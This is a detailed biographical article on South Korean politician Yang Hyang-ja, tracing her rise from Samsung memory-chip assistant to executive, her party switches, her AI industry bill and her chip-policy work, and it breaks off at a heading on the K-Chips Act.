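# Yang Hyang-ja: from Samsung memory engineer to South Korean politician

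## Background and three decades in Samsung's memory business, 1985–2015

Yang Hyang-ja (born 4 April 1967) is a South Korean politician and former Samsung Electronics executive. She comes from Hwasun, a county next to the south-western city of Gwangju, and joined Samsung at eighteen as an assistant to the researchers who designed its memory chips. By 2014 she was an executive director in the office that develops the company's flash memory. She left for politics at the end of 2015 and has since belonged to four parties.

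- 1985–2015: works in Samsung's memory chip business.
- 2016: joins the Democratic Party, loses the parliamentary election in the Gwangju constituency of Seo-gu B, and wins a two-year seat on the party's Supreme Council, its leadership body.
- 2018–2019: heads the state institute that trains civil servants, a post she gave up in July 2019 according to The Korea Times (2019).
- 2020–2024: represents Gwangju Seo-gu B in the National Assembly, South Korea's single-chamber parliament. She returns to the Supreme Council in August 2020.
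- July 2021: breaks with the Democratic Party and continues as an independent, a lawmaker who belongs to no party.
- June 2023: launches a small party of her own, Hope of Korea.
- January 2024: takes Hope of Korea into the Reform Party, for which she loses a parliamentary race in April.
- April 2025: applies to join the People Power Party in order to run for president, as reported in Asia Economy's *Yang Hyang-ja Leaves Reform New Party to Join People Power Party*, and loses its primary.
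- June 2026: loses the election for governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul.

In late October 2026 she criticised the winner of that last election at a meeting of the People Power Party's Supreme Council, according to *양향자 "추미애, '경기도 2등 시민 의식' 말한 못된 며느리"* (김, 2026). She has therefore sat on the leadership bodies of both the country's main parties.

### Honam and the two main parties

The Democratic Party is the main liberal party, and the People Power Party is the main conservative one. Both have had many predecessors under other names, but their regional strongholds have changed much less. Honam, the region around Gwangju, has voted heavily for the Democratic Party and its predecessors for decades, while the conservatives are strongest in the south-east. Military rule contributed a good deal to this divide. Presidents from the south-east governed the country in those years, and in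 May 1980 the army put down an uprising in Gwangju and killed many civilians. Kim Dae-jung, the opposition leader from Honam who became president in 1998, was just as important to the divide.

People from Honam have also long complained that government and big companies passed them over for promotion, and Yang presents her own career partly in these terms. Asia Economy's *Yang Hyang-ja Preliminary Candidate "This Time, Yang Hyang-ja Will Spread Confidence"* quoted her as saying, while she sought a nomination for the 2020 election, that she had overcome the limits of "academic background, region, and gender". Park's *Samsung Alum Yang Hyang-ja "Considering Supreme Council Member"* reported that a few months later she described her first candidacy, in 2016, as that of "a woman from Honam" who stepped forward to shore up the party's regional support.

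Conservatives had their own reasons to value Yang's origins. By 2022 the People Power Party was trying to win support beyond its usual base, an effort that Asia Economy's *Semiconductor Special Committee Chair Yang Hyang-ja Receives Love Call* called a "westward policy". A Gwangju lawmaker who knew the chip industry was an obvious person to court.

### Samsung's entry into memory chips

Yang worked in a business built on two kinds of data-storing chip, DRAM and flash memory. DRAM is fast working memory that holds each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it and loses its data when the power goes off. Flash memory traps the charge behind an insulating layer, where it can stay for years, which makes it suitable for phones and storage drives. Standard memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so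 manufacturers compete largely on cost. The first manufacturer to shrink its storage cells gets more bits from each slice of silicon, an advantage that depends heavily on the engineers who design the cells and the circuits around them.

Samsung began making chips through an acquisition in 1974 and announced its entry into the memory business in 1983, though it had little of the necessary knowledge at home. A former president of the company told Asia Economy that Samsung ran a laboratory in the United States where locally hired technicians developed DRAM, and that in 1984 it sent about thirty new engineers there to learn the work. The former president, who held an American doctorate, came back in 1985 to the research centre at Giheung, south of Seoul. That year Samsung also recruited Chin Dae-je, who had a Stanford doctorate and had been developing semiconductors at IBM.

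Samsung was thus staffing its memory research with highly credentialed people when it hired a teenager from a commercial high school, a type of school that prepared pupils for office jobs.

### From assistant to engineer

Accounts differ on whether Yang joined Samsung before or after she left school. Yoon wrote in 2020, in *Yang Hyang-ja, Gwangju Seo-gu Eul Preliminary Candidate, Vows 'Certain Victory'*, that she joined while attending Gwangju Girls' Commercial High School. Two other Asia Economy reports contain almost the same sentence, which suggests that all three drew on one campaign biography and should probably count as a single source. In other biographies, she graduated first.

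The disagreement over when Yang started work is small. The Korean school year ends in February, and a pupil born in April 1967 would normally have graduated in February 1986. Commercial schools commonly placed pupils with employers during their final months. Yang most likely started in late 1985 and received her diploma early in 1986, though a payroll record would be better evidence than any of the profiles. She would have been eighteen on both dates, and a biographer who wrote "after graduating" would have been only slightly imprecise.

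Her first job was as a research assistant in memory design. A memory designer repeats a single storage cell many times; the 256K DRAM that Samsung was making in the mid-1980s had 262,144 of them. Most of the ingenuity goes into the surrounding circuits, which select the right row and column, amplify a charge almost too faint to detect, and time each step of reading and writing. The designer then turns the circuit diagram into a layout, the exact pattern the factory will print on the silicon, where a mistake can cause months of delay.

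Much of this work was done by hand in those years. Asia Economy's *From Kim Kwang-ho to Kim Ki-nam* reports that engineers who worked on the 256K chip remembered that "my knees were all scraped from designing semiconductors", because they worked on drawings large enough to crawl over. An assistant in such an office would have copied, drawn and checked for the engineers, without responsibility for the design itself. The job was junior, but it put her in the room where engineers designed the chips, and a bright assistant could see how they did it.

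Few women worked there in any other capacity. Samsung began hiring female university graduates in earnest only in 1992, according to 이's mid-2000s article *여성인력 적극 활용해야 초일류기업으로 도약*. By then Yang had been at the company for more than six years. In the same article, Kang Woo-ran, a researcher at Samsung's economic institute, said that Korean companies still had far too few women in management.

Yang remembers the period warmly. When Lee Kun-hee, Samsung's chairman since 1987, died in October 2020, she wrote on Facebook that he had often visited the Giheung plant to encourage the staff. She wrote that Lee called chips a "conscience industry" and told workers that "the fate of the nation depends on your hands," as Won reported in *Yang Hyang-ja "Lee Kun-hee, I vividly remember him encouraging semiconductor employees"*. People rarely criticize the dead in condolence messages, and Yang could be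 more critical of Samsung at other times. In July 2020, she publicly sided with sick workers at its Gwangju plant. But the patriotic mood she described was real enough. The former president who had trained in America remembered engineers singing the national anthem at company dinners.

In the tribute, Yang credited Lee with making it possible for employees to study while working. She cited Samsung's in-house university and the "7.4 system", a working day from 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. that the company introduced in 1993.

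Yang earned both of her degrees outside Samsung's in-house university. She received a bachelor's degree in 2005 from what is now the Cyber University of Korea, a distance-learning institution that Samsung had helped to found, and a master's in 2008 from Sungkyunkwan University, which has close ties to the company. She had worked at Samsung since she was eighteen, and online study, which she could fit around a full-time job, was close to the only practical way for her to get a degree.

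Yang's degrees can hardly have made her an engineer, because she became an executive only nine years after her bachelor's degree and six years after her master's. Engineers in Samsung's memory business usually serve far longer than that before they reach a senior post. Hwang Sang-joon, whom Samsung put in charge of the whole memory business in November 2026, joined in 1996 with a master's degree and spent more than twenty-one years in DRAM design before taking over the flash design team, according to 박 (2026), in *HBM 경쟁력 회복 이끈 황상준…30년 삼성 개발자, 메모리 수장으로*. Yang had very probably moved from assisting to designing well before 2005 because of what she had learned at work. The degrees would have mattered later, when she was competing for an executive post with people like Hwang, who earned a doctorate while working at Samsung.

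Yang joined Samsung as a high school graduate but held two degrees by the time the company promoted her. Yoon's description of her as a "high school graduate" executive is therefore literally wrong, as is the label "Samsung High School Graduate Legend" in Won's report. Both refer to how she entered the company. Large Korean employers have traditionally recruited school-leavers and university graduates separately, into different grades and on different pay, and a later degree did not erase the difference.

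### The promotion of 2014

Samsung made Yang an executive director (*sangmu*) in 2014, a year earlier than usual for colleagues of her standing. The rank is below vice president and is where most new executives start. In November 2026, Samsung announced 131 promotions, including 78 to executive director, 39 to vice president and 14 to specialist technical ranks (김, 2026, *삼성전자 임원 131명 승진…역대 최대 실적에도 30명 줄이고 반도체 집중*). Eleven of those promoted were women, a record according to 고 (2026), in *삼성전자, 임원인사도 '반도체' 중점···'성과주의' 재확인*, which suggests that women in Yang's position were rare in 2014.

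Yang was not "the first female executive from Samsung Electronics", as the Asia Economy report on the conservatives' courtship of her described her. Lee Young-hee, a marketing specialist who had worked for Unilever and L'Oréal, joined the company in 2007 and held executive rank there years before Yang did. In December 2022, Lee became the company's first female president from outside the founding family (Asia News Network, 2022). Yang was the first woman to become an executive at Samsung Electronics after joining without a university education. Press coverage of her during the 2016 election described her in roughly those terms, and nothing in the later reporting contradicts this.

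Some accounts also overstate Yang's job at Samsung. Park, reporting an interview with Yang in 2020, gave her position as an executive director in the Flash Development Office of Samsung's memory division. Kim (2023), writing for Bloomberg, had her rising from researcher's assistant to "heading the key memory chip development division", though a photo caption with the article says only that she "helped lead" the memory division. *Samsung veteran sounds alarm on global chip war*, in the Australian Financial Review, repeats Kim's sentence but is a reprint of the Bloomberg story, not independent support.

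Park's version fits what is known of the organisation. The memory business as a whole had a different head, Jun Young-hyun, who took full responsibility for it in June 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jun Young-Hyun*. Below that level, Hwang's career shows that DRAM and flash had separate development offices, each with its own design team. These offices were large, and Hwang was a vice president while running the one for DRAM. Kyung Kye-hyun led the flash design team and then flash development, according to KoreaWho's *Kyung Kye-hyun*.

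It is still possible that Yang ran a unit inside the flash office that Bloomberg called a division. But an executive director would have been unusually junior to head the office itself. On the evidence, she was one of several executives in flash development and led neither the office nor the memory business.

An English-language Asia Economy profile says Samsung promoted her to "executive vice president", another version of her rank that is probably just a translation error. Other profiles from the same newspaper, including Yoon's, say executive director. The newspaper's English pages are not reliable on such details. For example, the headline of Kum's *Yang Hyang-ja Accepts Chairmanship of the Democratic Party Semiconductor Special Committee* names the wrong party, while the article makes clear that the proposal came from the People Power Party.

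Yang remained an executive for about two years. In late 2015 Moon Jae-in, then leader of the Democratic Party, recruited her as a candidate. She resigned from Samsung that December, at forty-eight, after thirty years with the company.

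## Entry into politics and first year as a Democratic lawmaker, 2016–2021

Yang left Samsung to join a party that was splitting in Honam, her home region. Chun Jung-bae, a former justice minister, had quit the Democrats early in 2015 and won a by-election in Gwangju Seo-gu B as an independent. That December Ahn Cheol-soo, a software entrepreneur and a rival of Moon's, also left. Several Honam lawmakers followed Ahn into what became the People's Party, and Chun joined them. People in Honam often complained that the Democrats took the region's votes but gave the important positions to people from elsewhere. Moon was badly placed to answer this complaint because he came from the south-east.

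He responded by recruiting people from outside politics. Yang was a good fit because she was from Honam, knew the country's largest export industry, and could speak to voters who had never been to university. She later cited the party's support in Honam as her reason for joining too, but when she joined in January 2016 she spoke mostly about unfairness. She said she did not want to tell young people that they would succeed if they tried as hard as she had.

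She could probably have had an easier seat. Asia Economy reported during her next campaign that the party had offered her a constituency around Seoul or a place on its national list. Parties fill seats from these lists according to their share of the vote, so a high place nearly guarantees a seat. Yang chose Seo-gu B, where by this account nobody else wanted to stand. The story comes from her own side, shortly before party officials were due to interview her about her contributions, but it is believable because few Democrats can have wanted to face Chun.

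In July 2020 Yang gave a different account of her nomination for Gwangju. Won reported in *Yang Hyang-ja Declares Candidacy for Supreme Council Member* that she said she had never disobeyed the party, even when it assigned her to difficult districts. Perhaps the party made its offer, heard her preference and then nominated her for Gwangju, which would make both accounts roughly true.

Chun beat Yang comfortably in April 2016. She came second with 24,603 votes, or 31.48%. The People's Party won all eight seats in Gwangju, so it is hard to see how any Democrat could have won this one. The Democrats did well in the rest of the country and became the largest party by one seat, so Yang would very likely have entered the Assembly four years earlier if she had run outside Gwangju.

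### Four years without a seat

Yang had resigned from her previous career, and she stayed in politics after her defeat. Within four months, in August 2016, party members chose her to chair the national women's committee, which under the rules of the time gave her a seat on the party's leadership body, the Supreme Council. She defeated Yoo Eun-hae, a sitting lawmaker. The party had just lost Gwangju and had good reason to want someone from the region in its leadership. Yang was also closely identified with Moon, who remained popular with the members.

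During her two years on the council, Yang did not have the office and paid staff in the Assembly building that lawmakers have. She later complained that she had worked with "no proper desk or office" because she was an outsider. She also led the party's election committee in Gwangju for a time, which kept her visible in the city where she would have to run again.

Moon became president in May 2017, and in August 2018 his government put Yang in charge of the National Human Resource Management Institute (also translated in the press as the National Human Resources Development Institute), which trains civil servants under the Ministry of Personnel Management. She was the first woman to run it since the government created the post in the 1960s. Because civil servants have to stay out of party politics, she gave up her party membership while she held the job. The appointment can be defended on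 its merits, since Yang had learned a demanding profession almost entirely at work and knew how a large company trains its people. It was also the kind of post that governments give to loyal supporters who have lost an election.

She stayed for eleven months. Her term formally ended on 1 August 2019, which probably explains why some reports date her resignation to July and others to August. By one account, she resigned to prepare for the 2020 election, but her campaign said she left at the party's call because of a trade dispute with Japan. In July 2019 the Japanese government had restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals that chip and display makers need. The Democrats set up a special committee on what they called Japan's economic aggression, and Yang became its vice-chair.

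The dates fit the campaign's account fairly well. She left about four weeks after the restrictions took effect and more than eight months before the election, far earlier than the law required of a civil servant running for office. But the committee was also a very good place for a future candidate, because it dealt with the industry she knew better than anyone else in the party, during a dispute that most Koreans were following closely. She told Park that she had monitored how companies were coping and proposed a firm diplomatic line towards Tokyo. In December 2019 she registered as a preliminary candidate in Seo-gu B.

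### The second contest with Chun, 2020

By then the Democratic nomination in Gwangju was valuable, and Yang had to compete for it. The central party interviewed her on 10 February 2020. The interview counted directly for only 10% of the score, but Asia Economy noted that it could also influence another 50%, which was based on judgements of things like a candidate's identity and contribution to the party. Yang planned to spend her one-minute introduction on those two things, where her losing campaign in 2016 and her party work since then were assets. She received the nomination certificate on 20 March.

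In April she defeated Chun with 61,279 votes, or 75.83%, up more than 44 percentage points from 2016. Judging by her vote totals and shares, about 78,000 people cast valid votes in 2016 and about 81,000 in 2020, so turnout can explain very little of the change. Most of her additional 36,676 votes must have come from people who had previously supported Chun or another candidate.

Those voters had several reasons to switch that had little to do with Yang. The People's Party had merged, split and disappeared, and Chun was now running for one of its remnants, the Minsaeng Party, which won no seats. Moon's government was popular for its handling of the first wave of Covid-19, and the Democrats and their sister party took 180 of the Assembly's 300 seats, including all eight in Gwangju. Given that sweep, any Democratic candidate would probably have won Seo-gu B.

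Her own standing mattered more in winning the nomination. In 2016 she was a political novice with an unusual life story, running against a former minister. By 2020 she had sat on the party's leadership body and run a government institute, and she had not abandoned the city after losing there. She entered the Assembly as the only woman to represent a Honam constituency.

Yang campaigned on jobs, and her main pledge, as Yoon reported, was a "future car one-stop cluster" in Gwangju that would cover everything from research to finished vehicles. The city already had the Gwangju-type job model, in which workers at a new car plant accept lower wages than the big manufacturers pay, and public authorities help with costs such as housing. Yang thought Gwangju first needed companies that were willing to invest. In an interview a week after the election, she told Park and Won, in *Yang Hyang-ja "Gwangju-type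 Job Model, Samsung Can Play a Role"*, that the argument over the scheme was like asking people to choose between two noodle dishes with "no ingredients or chef".

Yang had Samsung in mind. It already made electronic components for cars, and she said she had put proposals to it and understood that it was considering them. Her reasons for it to come included an artificial intelligence cluster, a planned energy university and the chance that the government would make the area a free economic zone. This was a sensible use of her contacts, but it was also a weakness in the pledge, because a lawmaker could improve the terms on offer while only Samsung could decide to build. Yang was also starting her term by asking her former employer for a favour on behalf of her constituents, a few months before she became involved in a public argument about its influence over her.

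### Return to the Supreme Council

Yang had been a lawmaker for less than two months when she began to consider another run for the Supreme Council. The timing suited her because Moon had announced the Korean New Deal in July 2020, a large public investment programme with digital and green halves, and she could present herself as one of the few Democrats who understood the technology. Voters at the party convention each had two votes for the council, and Yang asked them to use one "for the economy".

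Her programme included a standing forum to connect the party, the government and the president's office with the technology industry. She also proposed reviving the post of deputy prime minister for science and technology, which had existed under President Roh Moo-hyun in the 2000s. Remembering her own years without a desk, she promised to open the central party to members from the regions and those without seats. She pointed out that she was the only woman in the party who represented a district outside Seoul and Gyeonggi.

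The party had discussed reserving 30% of the council for women, but decided in mid-July to keep its existing rule, which required at least one. Yang said she would compete as an economic expert and did not want to be seen as the women's quota candidate. Ten days later a preliminary round eliminated Lee Jae-jung, the only other woman, so the rule guaranteed Yang a place before the main vote. She finished fifth in that vote on 29 August, which would have won her one of the five places even without the rule.

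In September, the new party leader, Lee Nak-yon, made her one of two deputy chairs of the committee overseeing the party's work on the New Deal. She also took charge of a task force on the economy and living standards. This was about as much responsibility as a first-term lawmaker could expect within four months of taking her seat. She owed it partly to Moon's patronage, but the party was also short of people with her background. Many of its leading figures had come up through student activism, the law or the civil service, and few had run anything in a technology company.

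### Samsung shares and the trial of Lee Jae-yong

Yang's Samsung background also gave people grounds to distrust her. When the new Assembly began on 30 May 2020, she and her husband, who had also worked for Samsung Electronics, owned 27,100 of its shares. They had acquired them over many years through the company's employee share scheme. Kang's *Yang Hyang-ja Sells All Samsung Electronics Shares* reported on 2 September that the couple had sold them all. The shares were worth about 1.5 billion won, and the tax came to more than 300 million. The tax was about a fifth of the proceeds, which suggests that the couple had paid very little for most of the shares.

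South Korean law requires lawmakers to sell shares connected to their duties or place them in a blind trust, whose manager controls the assets without the owner's involvement. Lawmakers may keep the shares if a review committee finds no connection. Yang sat on the Strategy and Finance Committee, which handles economic policy and taxation, and concluded that its work could affect private companies. She told Kang that she had not considered a trust and wanted to remove any possibility of a conflict of interest.

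Selling the shares was her cleanest option. A blind trust would have offered weak protection at first, because she would have known what it held until the manager sold the shares. Asking the review committee for permission to keep them would have been worse, at least politically. But Kang did not give the date of the sale, and the household may still have owned the shares at the end of June, when Yang spoke about the legal troubles of Samsung's vice chairman.

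The vice chairman, Lee Jae-yong, ran the whole Samsung group in practice and was on trial for bribing a confidante of former president Park Geun-hye. In a separate case, prosecutors were considering charges over a 2015 merger that had strengthened his control of the group. On 26 June 2020 a panel of outside experts advised them to drop the merger investigation and not to indict him. Three days later Yang said the prosecutors should respect that advice. She wondered whether it was normal for Lee to have been on trial for four years, though that figure is right only if counted from the start of the bribery investigation in late 2016. She said on YTN radio that people who had worked closely with him often told her decisions at Samsung were too slow. She added, "I think the prosecution should focus on its core duties."

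Lee Han-sang, a professor at Korea University, went on the same station and accused her of "blatantly defending" her former boss's illegal succession. He also said that Samsung executives had lobbied her, as Won reported in *Yang Hyang-ja*. On the evening of 30 June, Yang denied any lobbying on Facebook, called it unacceptable to broadcast the claim without checking it, and demanded an apology. She wrote that anyone who commits a crime must be punished and that the vice chairman was no exception. She said she had been defending the engineers who built Samsung, and had wanted to end the uncertainty for companies and their technical staff as soon as possible.

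Nothing in Won's report supports the claim about lobbying, and Yang had reason to be angry about it. She had said herself, on the radio and in an April interview about her proposals for Gwangju, that she was in touch with people from Samsung. But a former executive will naturally know other executives, and lobbying is not needed to explain her views. She had already said in the April interview that the law should deal with misconduct by owners and with succession problems, while government should actively support the business itself. She had also hoped that people would take a less negative view of Samsung.

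The professor's other complaint is harder to dismiss. Yang may have been thinking about engineers, but she recommended that prosecutors follow the panel's advice to leave Lee Jae-yong alone, and he would have been the first to benefit. Her argument also assumed that a company with more than 100,000 employees could not make decisions properly while one man was in court. When Park asked her about the remarks two weeks later, she conceded that, given her past, people might see her as speaking for the corporate side, but she did not withdraw them. She said thirty years on what she called the technology battlefield had taught her that companies must be able to decide quickly. The prosecutors ignored the panel and indicted Lee on 1 September, the day before Kang's report on the shares. The courts eventually acquitted him in the merger case, though he went back to prison for bribery in January 2021.

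### Injured workers in Gwangju

At the end of July Yang sided against Samsung in a dispute over injured workers at its plant in Gwangju's Hanam industrial complex. News reports said the company's attitude was keeping workers there from claiming compensation. A trade union survey had found that many of them suffered from muscle and joint disorders and had never filed a claim. In *Yang Hyang-ja, Former Samsung Employee, Responds "Devastated... World-Class Samsung"*, Park quoted her reply: "If true, this is devastating." She apologised to the workers, both as a lawmaker for Gwangju and as a former Samsung employee.

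She then wrote that she had often worked more than fifteen hours a day at Samsung, and had sometimes been dizzy or vomited from exhaustion while trying to meet a schedule. She had taken this for granted at the time but no longer thought it normal. Yoon's *Representative Yang Hyang-ja*, a second account of the same post, reported her saying that a first-class company must also have a first-class attitude towards its workers. The post gave a much less comfortable picture of the memory business than her tribute to Lee Kun-hee did three months later.

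The post is limited evidence of Yang's views, since the workers were in her city, she was campaigning for the Supreme Council, and the words "if true" left Samsung room to dispute the facts. Still, a politician who simply represented Samsung in the Assembly would have had no need to write it. Yang seems to have identified with the people who did the technical work and to have believed that their interests and the company's were normally the same, which would explain both her impatience with the prosecutors in June and her anger in July.

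### The AI industry bill

On 3 September 2020, the day after the report on her shares, Yang announced a bill to promote the artificial intelligence industry. Under the bill, the government would draw up a basic plan, and a new committee under the prime minister would coordinate policies that ministries were then pursuing separately. Specialist AI companies would get tax reductions and help with technology and equipment. The government could also designate special zones for the industry.

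Yang argued that South Korea was strong in information technology but weak in AI. Yoon's *Assemblywoman Yang Hyang-ja Proposes the "Act on Fostering the Artificial Intelligence Industry"* reports that she cited a 2018 survey of 200 domestic companies, in which 12.5% said they were using AI in their work and 16% were preparing to. The bill would also have benefited her constituents in Gwangju, which was spending about 400 billion won on an AI complex between 2020 and 2024 and was about to start building a large data centre. The bill's special zones and tax breaks for AI would have helped to fill the complex.

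The bill did include a duty to prevent discrimination, bias and violations of human rights at every stage of the technology. *초거대 AI 한눈에 보기* (2023), a National Assembly Library fact book that summarises all the AI bills of that parliament, lists it as bill 2103515, with 23 sponsors. The summary mentions no testing for dangerous failures and no stricter rules for riskier uses, both of which people would now expect in a law on AI safety. Other lawmakers soon went further. A July 2021 bill would have required notice to users and a report to the authorities when AI was used in areas that directly affect human life, physical safety and dignity, and a November 2021 bill proposed a committee on high-risk AI. Yang's duty was a reasonable start for September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, but most of her bill was about helping the industry grow.

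The bill never became law. On 14 February 2023, after Yang had left the Democrats, a subcommittee merged it with six others, including the two later bills with stronger safeguards, into a single alternative bill. The alternative then stalled. Civic groups objected to its principle of allowing new AI products first and regulating them afterwards, and it expired when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*.

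The next Assembly passed an AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the act provides for a master plan, a national committee and support for industrial clusters, all of which have counterparts in Yang's bill. It also establishes an AI Safety Institute. The resemblance is weak evidence of her influence, because another lawmaker had proposed a basic plan and a committee two months before she did. The act formally merged 19 bills, all from the new Assembly. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), by the law firm Shin & Kim, lists the lawmakers behind those bills. Yang, who had lost her seat in April 2024, is not among them.

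## The break with the Democratic Party and chip policy as an independent, 2021–2023

Yang's career in the Democratic Party ended over a sexual harassment case in her constituency office. A male relative in his fifties worked there after the 2020 election. Some press reports call him her accounting manager, and others call him her special aide. A woman in her twenties who worked under him accused him of sexually harassing her repeatedly over several months.

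Yang reported the matter to the party's floor leader on 14 June 2021. Two days later he told the Gwangju branch to look into it, as Park reported in *Democratic Party*. A party spokeswoman later said that the branch had kept its inquiry quiet to protect the woman. The press broke the story on 22 June, and the party apologised the next day.

On 24 June Yang asked the police in Gwangju to investigate her relative. She apologised to the woman and her family and said, "I take full responsibility for this incident," according to Oh's *Yang Hyang-ja on Employee Sexual Misconduct Allegations*. She had waited ten days after telling the party, so the publicity may well have hurried her.

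The People Power Party accused Yang that same day of protecting the man in private while promising in public to protect the woman. As Park recounted in *Yeo*, the party's spokeswoman cited press reports of a letter to Yang from the Gwangju branch, which had reportedly asked her to stay away from the woman and stop making remarks that could hurt her further. The spokeswoman also claimed that Yang had denied any sexual assault had occurred. These accusations came from a rival party, but the last one resembled what Yang's own party soon held against her.

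On 12 July the Democratic Party's ethics tribunal decided to expel Yang, mainly for what Koreans call secondary victimisation, or further harm to a victim from how others talk about the offence or respond to it. The tribunal objected in particular that Yang had denied in interviews that sexual violence had taken place.

### The criminal cases

Yang continued to answer the tribunal by saying that investigators had cleared her of secondary victimisation in September 2021. Koo's *Three Major Legislative Directions* reports that she repeated this in a radio interview in July 2022, and Asia Economy also reported that the police had cleared her. This does not show that the tribunal was wrong, because the police had to decide whether she had committed a crime, while a party can discipline a lawmaker for conduct that falls well short of one.

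The relative confessed in court, and on 12 November 2021 the Gwangju District Court convicted him of indecent assault through abuse of authority at work and sentenced him to a year in prison. According to Park, in *'Female Intern Sexual Harassment' Former Special Advisor Yang Hyang-ja Sentenced*, the judge considered the harassment mild but frequent. The relative had a large say in hiring the woman and had proposed overnight trips unrelated to work. The judge also found that press coverage had unintentionally harmed her further, but Park's account of the ruling does not connect this harm to Yang's actions.

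Prosecutors had asked for four years, and both sides appealed. In February 2022 the appeal court suspended the sentence for two years, partly because the man had reached a settlement with the woman, as Park reported in *'Female Intern Sexual Assault' Former Special Advisor Yang Hyang-ja Reduced Sentence*. He also had to complete forty hours of treatment. The courts barred him from working with children and disabled people for two years, as Park's *Prosecution Appeals First Trial Sentence as Unfair* makes clear, but two of the English reports mistranslate this as an order to do such work.

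According to Yoon in *Special Advisor Yang Hyang-ja Accused of Sexual Harassment Also Faces Charges*, police had meanwhile investigated whether he and a secretary had embezzled tens of millions of won from Yang's political funds. He stood trial separately over holiday gifts to people in the constituency.

### How she left the party

Asia Economy's reporters disagree about whether the party expelled Yang. Two of its 2022 articles report that it did, while Lee Gyehwa's *Democrats cheer for Lee Jae-myung's 'Gaeddal'*, from the same year, reports that she left voluntarily in August 2021. Yang has described it both ways, referring in May 2022 to suspicions that had made her leave and two months later to the reasons for her expulsion.

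Yang most likely left the party before her colleagues could vote to expel her. Under South Korea's Political Parties Act, a party can expel a sitting lawmaker only if at least half of its lawmakers agree, so the tribunal could not remove her by itself, and a lawmaker in this position has some time to leave first. Kim Byung-kee, a former Democratic floor leader, refused to leave voluntarily when the tribunal ruled against him in January 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DP votes to expel former floor leader Kim Byung-kee over alleged misconduct* (2026). The exact date of Yang's departure is uncertain, but she was an independent by 30 August, when Jeong described her as one in *Police Investigate Allegations That Former Aide to Yang Hyang-ja Received Activity Fees*.

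The break with the party made little difference to Yang's position in the Assembly. Lawmakers elected from a party list lose their seats if they resign from the party, but those who represent a constituency keep theirs. Yang represented a constituency and had almost three years left in her term.

### The prosecution bill and the failed return

She applied to rejoin the party at the end of 2021, when its presidential candidate, Lee Jae-myung, wanted to bring former members back before the March election. Lee lost narrowly to Yoon Suk-yeol, a former prosecutor general running for the People Power Party. Yang's application was still pending in April, when the Democrats tried to pass a bill removing most of prosecutors' remaining powers to conduct their own investigations. They wanted it in force before Moon left office on 9 May.

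Yang became important to this plan on 7 April, when she was moved from the Strategy and Finance Committee to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which was handling the bill. The People Power Party could delay the bill there by sending it to a six-member mediation panel for up to ninety days. The Democrats, as the largest party, would fill three of the panel's seats, and four votes were enough to end its work. With Yang in one of the other seats, they appeared to have their fourth vote.

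She had a strong personal reason to support the bill, but she publicly opposed it. A statement against the bill circulated under her name on 19 April, and she confirmed the next day that she had written it "out of conscience". Kim reports in *Yang Hyang-ja "Shocked by Min Hyung-bae's Idea to Leave Party"* that she called prosecutorial reform a "historical mission" that needed more careful thought.

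The Democrats found another fourth vote when Min Hyung-bae, one of their own lawmakers, left the party to sit on the panel as an independent. Yang said she was appalled by the idea. The Assembly had passed the legislation by 3 May. In March 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled that the committee's chair had violated the rights of opposition lawmakers in pushing the bill through, but it let the law stand. The ruling supports Yang's objection to the method, but not necessarily her doubts about the bill.

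Yang's stand on the bill is the clearest case in her time in the Assembly of her acting against her own immediate interest. The conservatives had just won the presidency and were quick to praise her. Their floor leader, Kweon Seong-dong, said there was much to learn from her courage. A cynic might suspect that she was hoping for a reward from them, but she did not join them for another three years.

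On 18 May she withdrew her application. "The Democratic Party I joined is not the current Democratic Party," she wrote on Facebook, and compared it to an army marching in step. She called on Lee and on Song Young-gil, who had led the party during the presidential campaign, to withdraw from the 1 June elections. She accused the party of playing to Lee's most enthusiastic young supporters like "YouTubers dancing for super chats", which are viewers' tips during live broadcasts. Yoon reports in *Yang Hyang-ja "Lee Jae-myung and Song Young-gil candidates should withdraw"* that she hoped her former colleagues would ask whether they had become monsters while fighting monsters.

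Yang had predicted that the Democratic Party would probably lose the local elections, and it lost them badly. She still did not rule out going back, telling YTN radio in July that she loved the party and would not hesitate if she could help reform it. But Lee became its leader in August, and there was little chance of her returning after what she had written about him.

### The semiconductor committee

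By then she was chairing a special committee on the chip industry for the People Power Party. The party had begun to set it up after President Yoon called for more chip engineers in early June 2022, and its policy chief, Seong Il-jong, asked Yang to lead it. Her thirty years in memory chips were the obvious qualification, but she had also become an independent within the past year. That let her take a post that a Democrat could hardly have accepted, and it made the committee look bipartisan, which appointing one of the ruling party's own lawmakers would not have done.

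Yang made her acceptance conditional on a committee of the whole National Assembly, with the government, companies and universities taking part. Kum reported that Yang accepted on 26 June, saying she had been promised that one would be established as soon as the Assembly opened. She said the committee would be open to people of any party and that she would not join a party herself.

The committee Yang chaired from 28 June was still a People Power Party committee. The Assembly set up a cross-party committee on advanced industries only months later, chaired by a conservative lawmaker. As a party body, Yang's committee could draft bills and draw attention to them, but the bills then had to pass through the Assembly's standing committees and a chamber in which the Democrats had a majority. Her committee split into subcommittees for its main subjects, and Yang planned field visits and meetings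 with an advisory group so that people in the industry could comment before the bills were introduced. She wanted the bills ready by August.

She set out three aims on YTN on 8 July: lighter regulation, more investment through tax credits, and more trained people. On regulation, she said that companies' biggest difficulty was waiting for infrastructure permits. Samsung's plant in Xi'an, China, had gone from ground-breaking to operation in less than two years, while its plant at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, had taken more than seven.

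Yang's comparison of Pyeongtaek with Xi'an is unfair. Samsung broke ground at Pyeongtaek in May 2015 and began production there in July 2017. That was only a few months longer than it took in Xi'an. Yang probably counted from around the end of 2010, when Samsung first agreed to take the site. But her complaint about permits does not depend on the figure, because building the factory was not the slow part in Korea. A dispute with residents over a power line for Pyeongtaek, for example, lasted about five years.

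She also based her case for tax credits on other governments' policies, citing a 25% credit in the United States, subsidies of up to 40% in the European Union, and corporate tax exemptions in China. The American credit was still before Congress when she cited it and became law in August.

Training was the most awkward of the three for a lawmaker from Gwangju. Yang complained that universities in and around Seoul, where the best students gather, could not easily expand. The limits exist partly to stop the capital from drawing people away from the rest of the country, and universities in regions like Honam had good reason to want them kept. She was arguing as someone from the industry, against what many of her constituents would have seen as their interest.

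### The K-Chips Act

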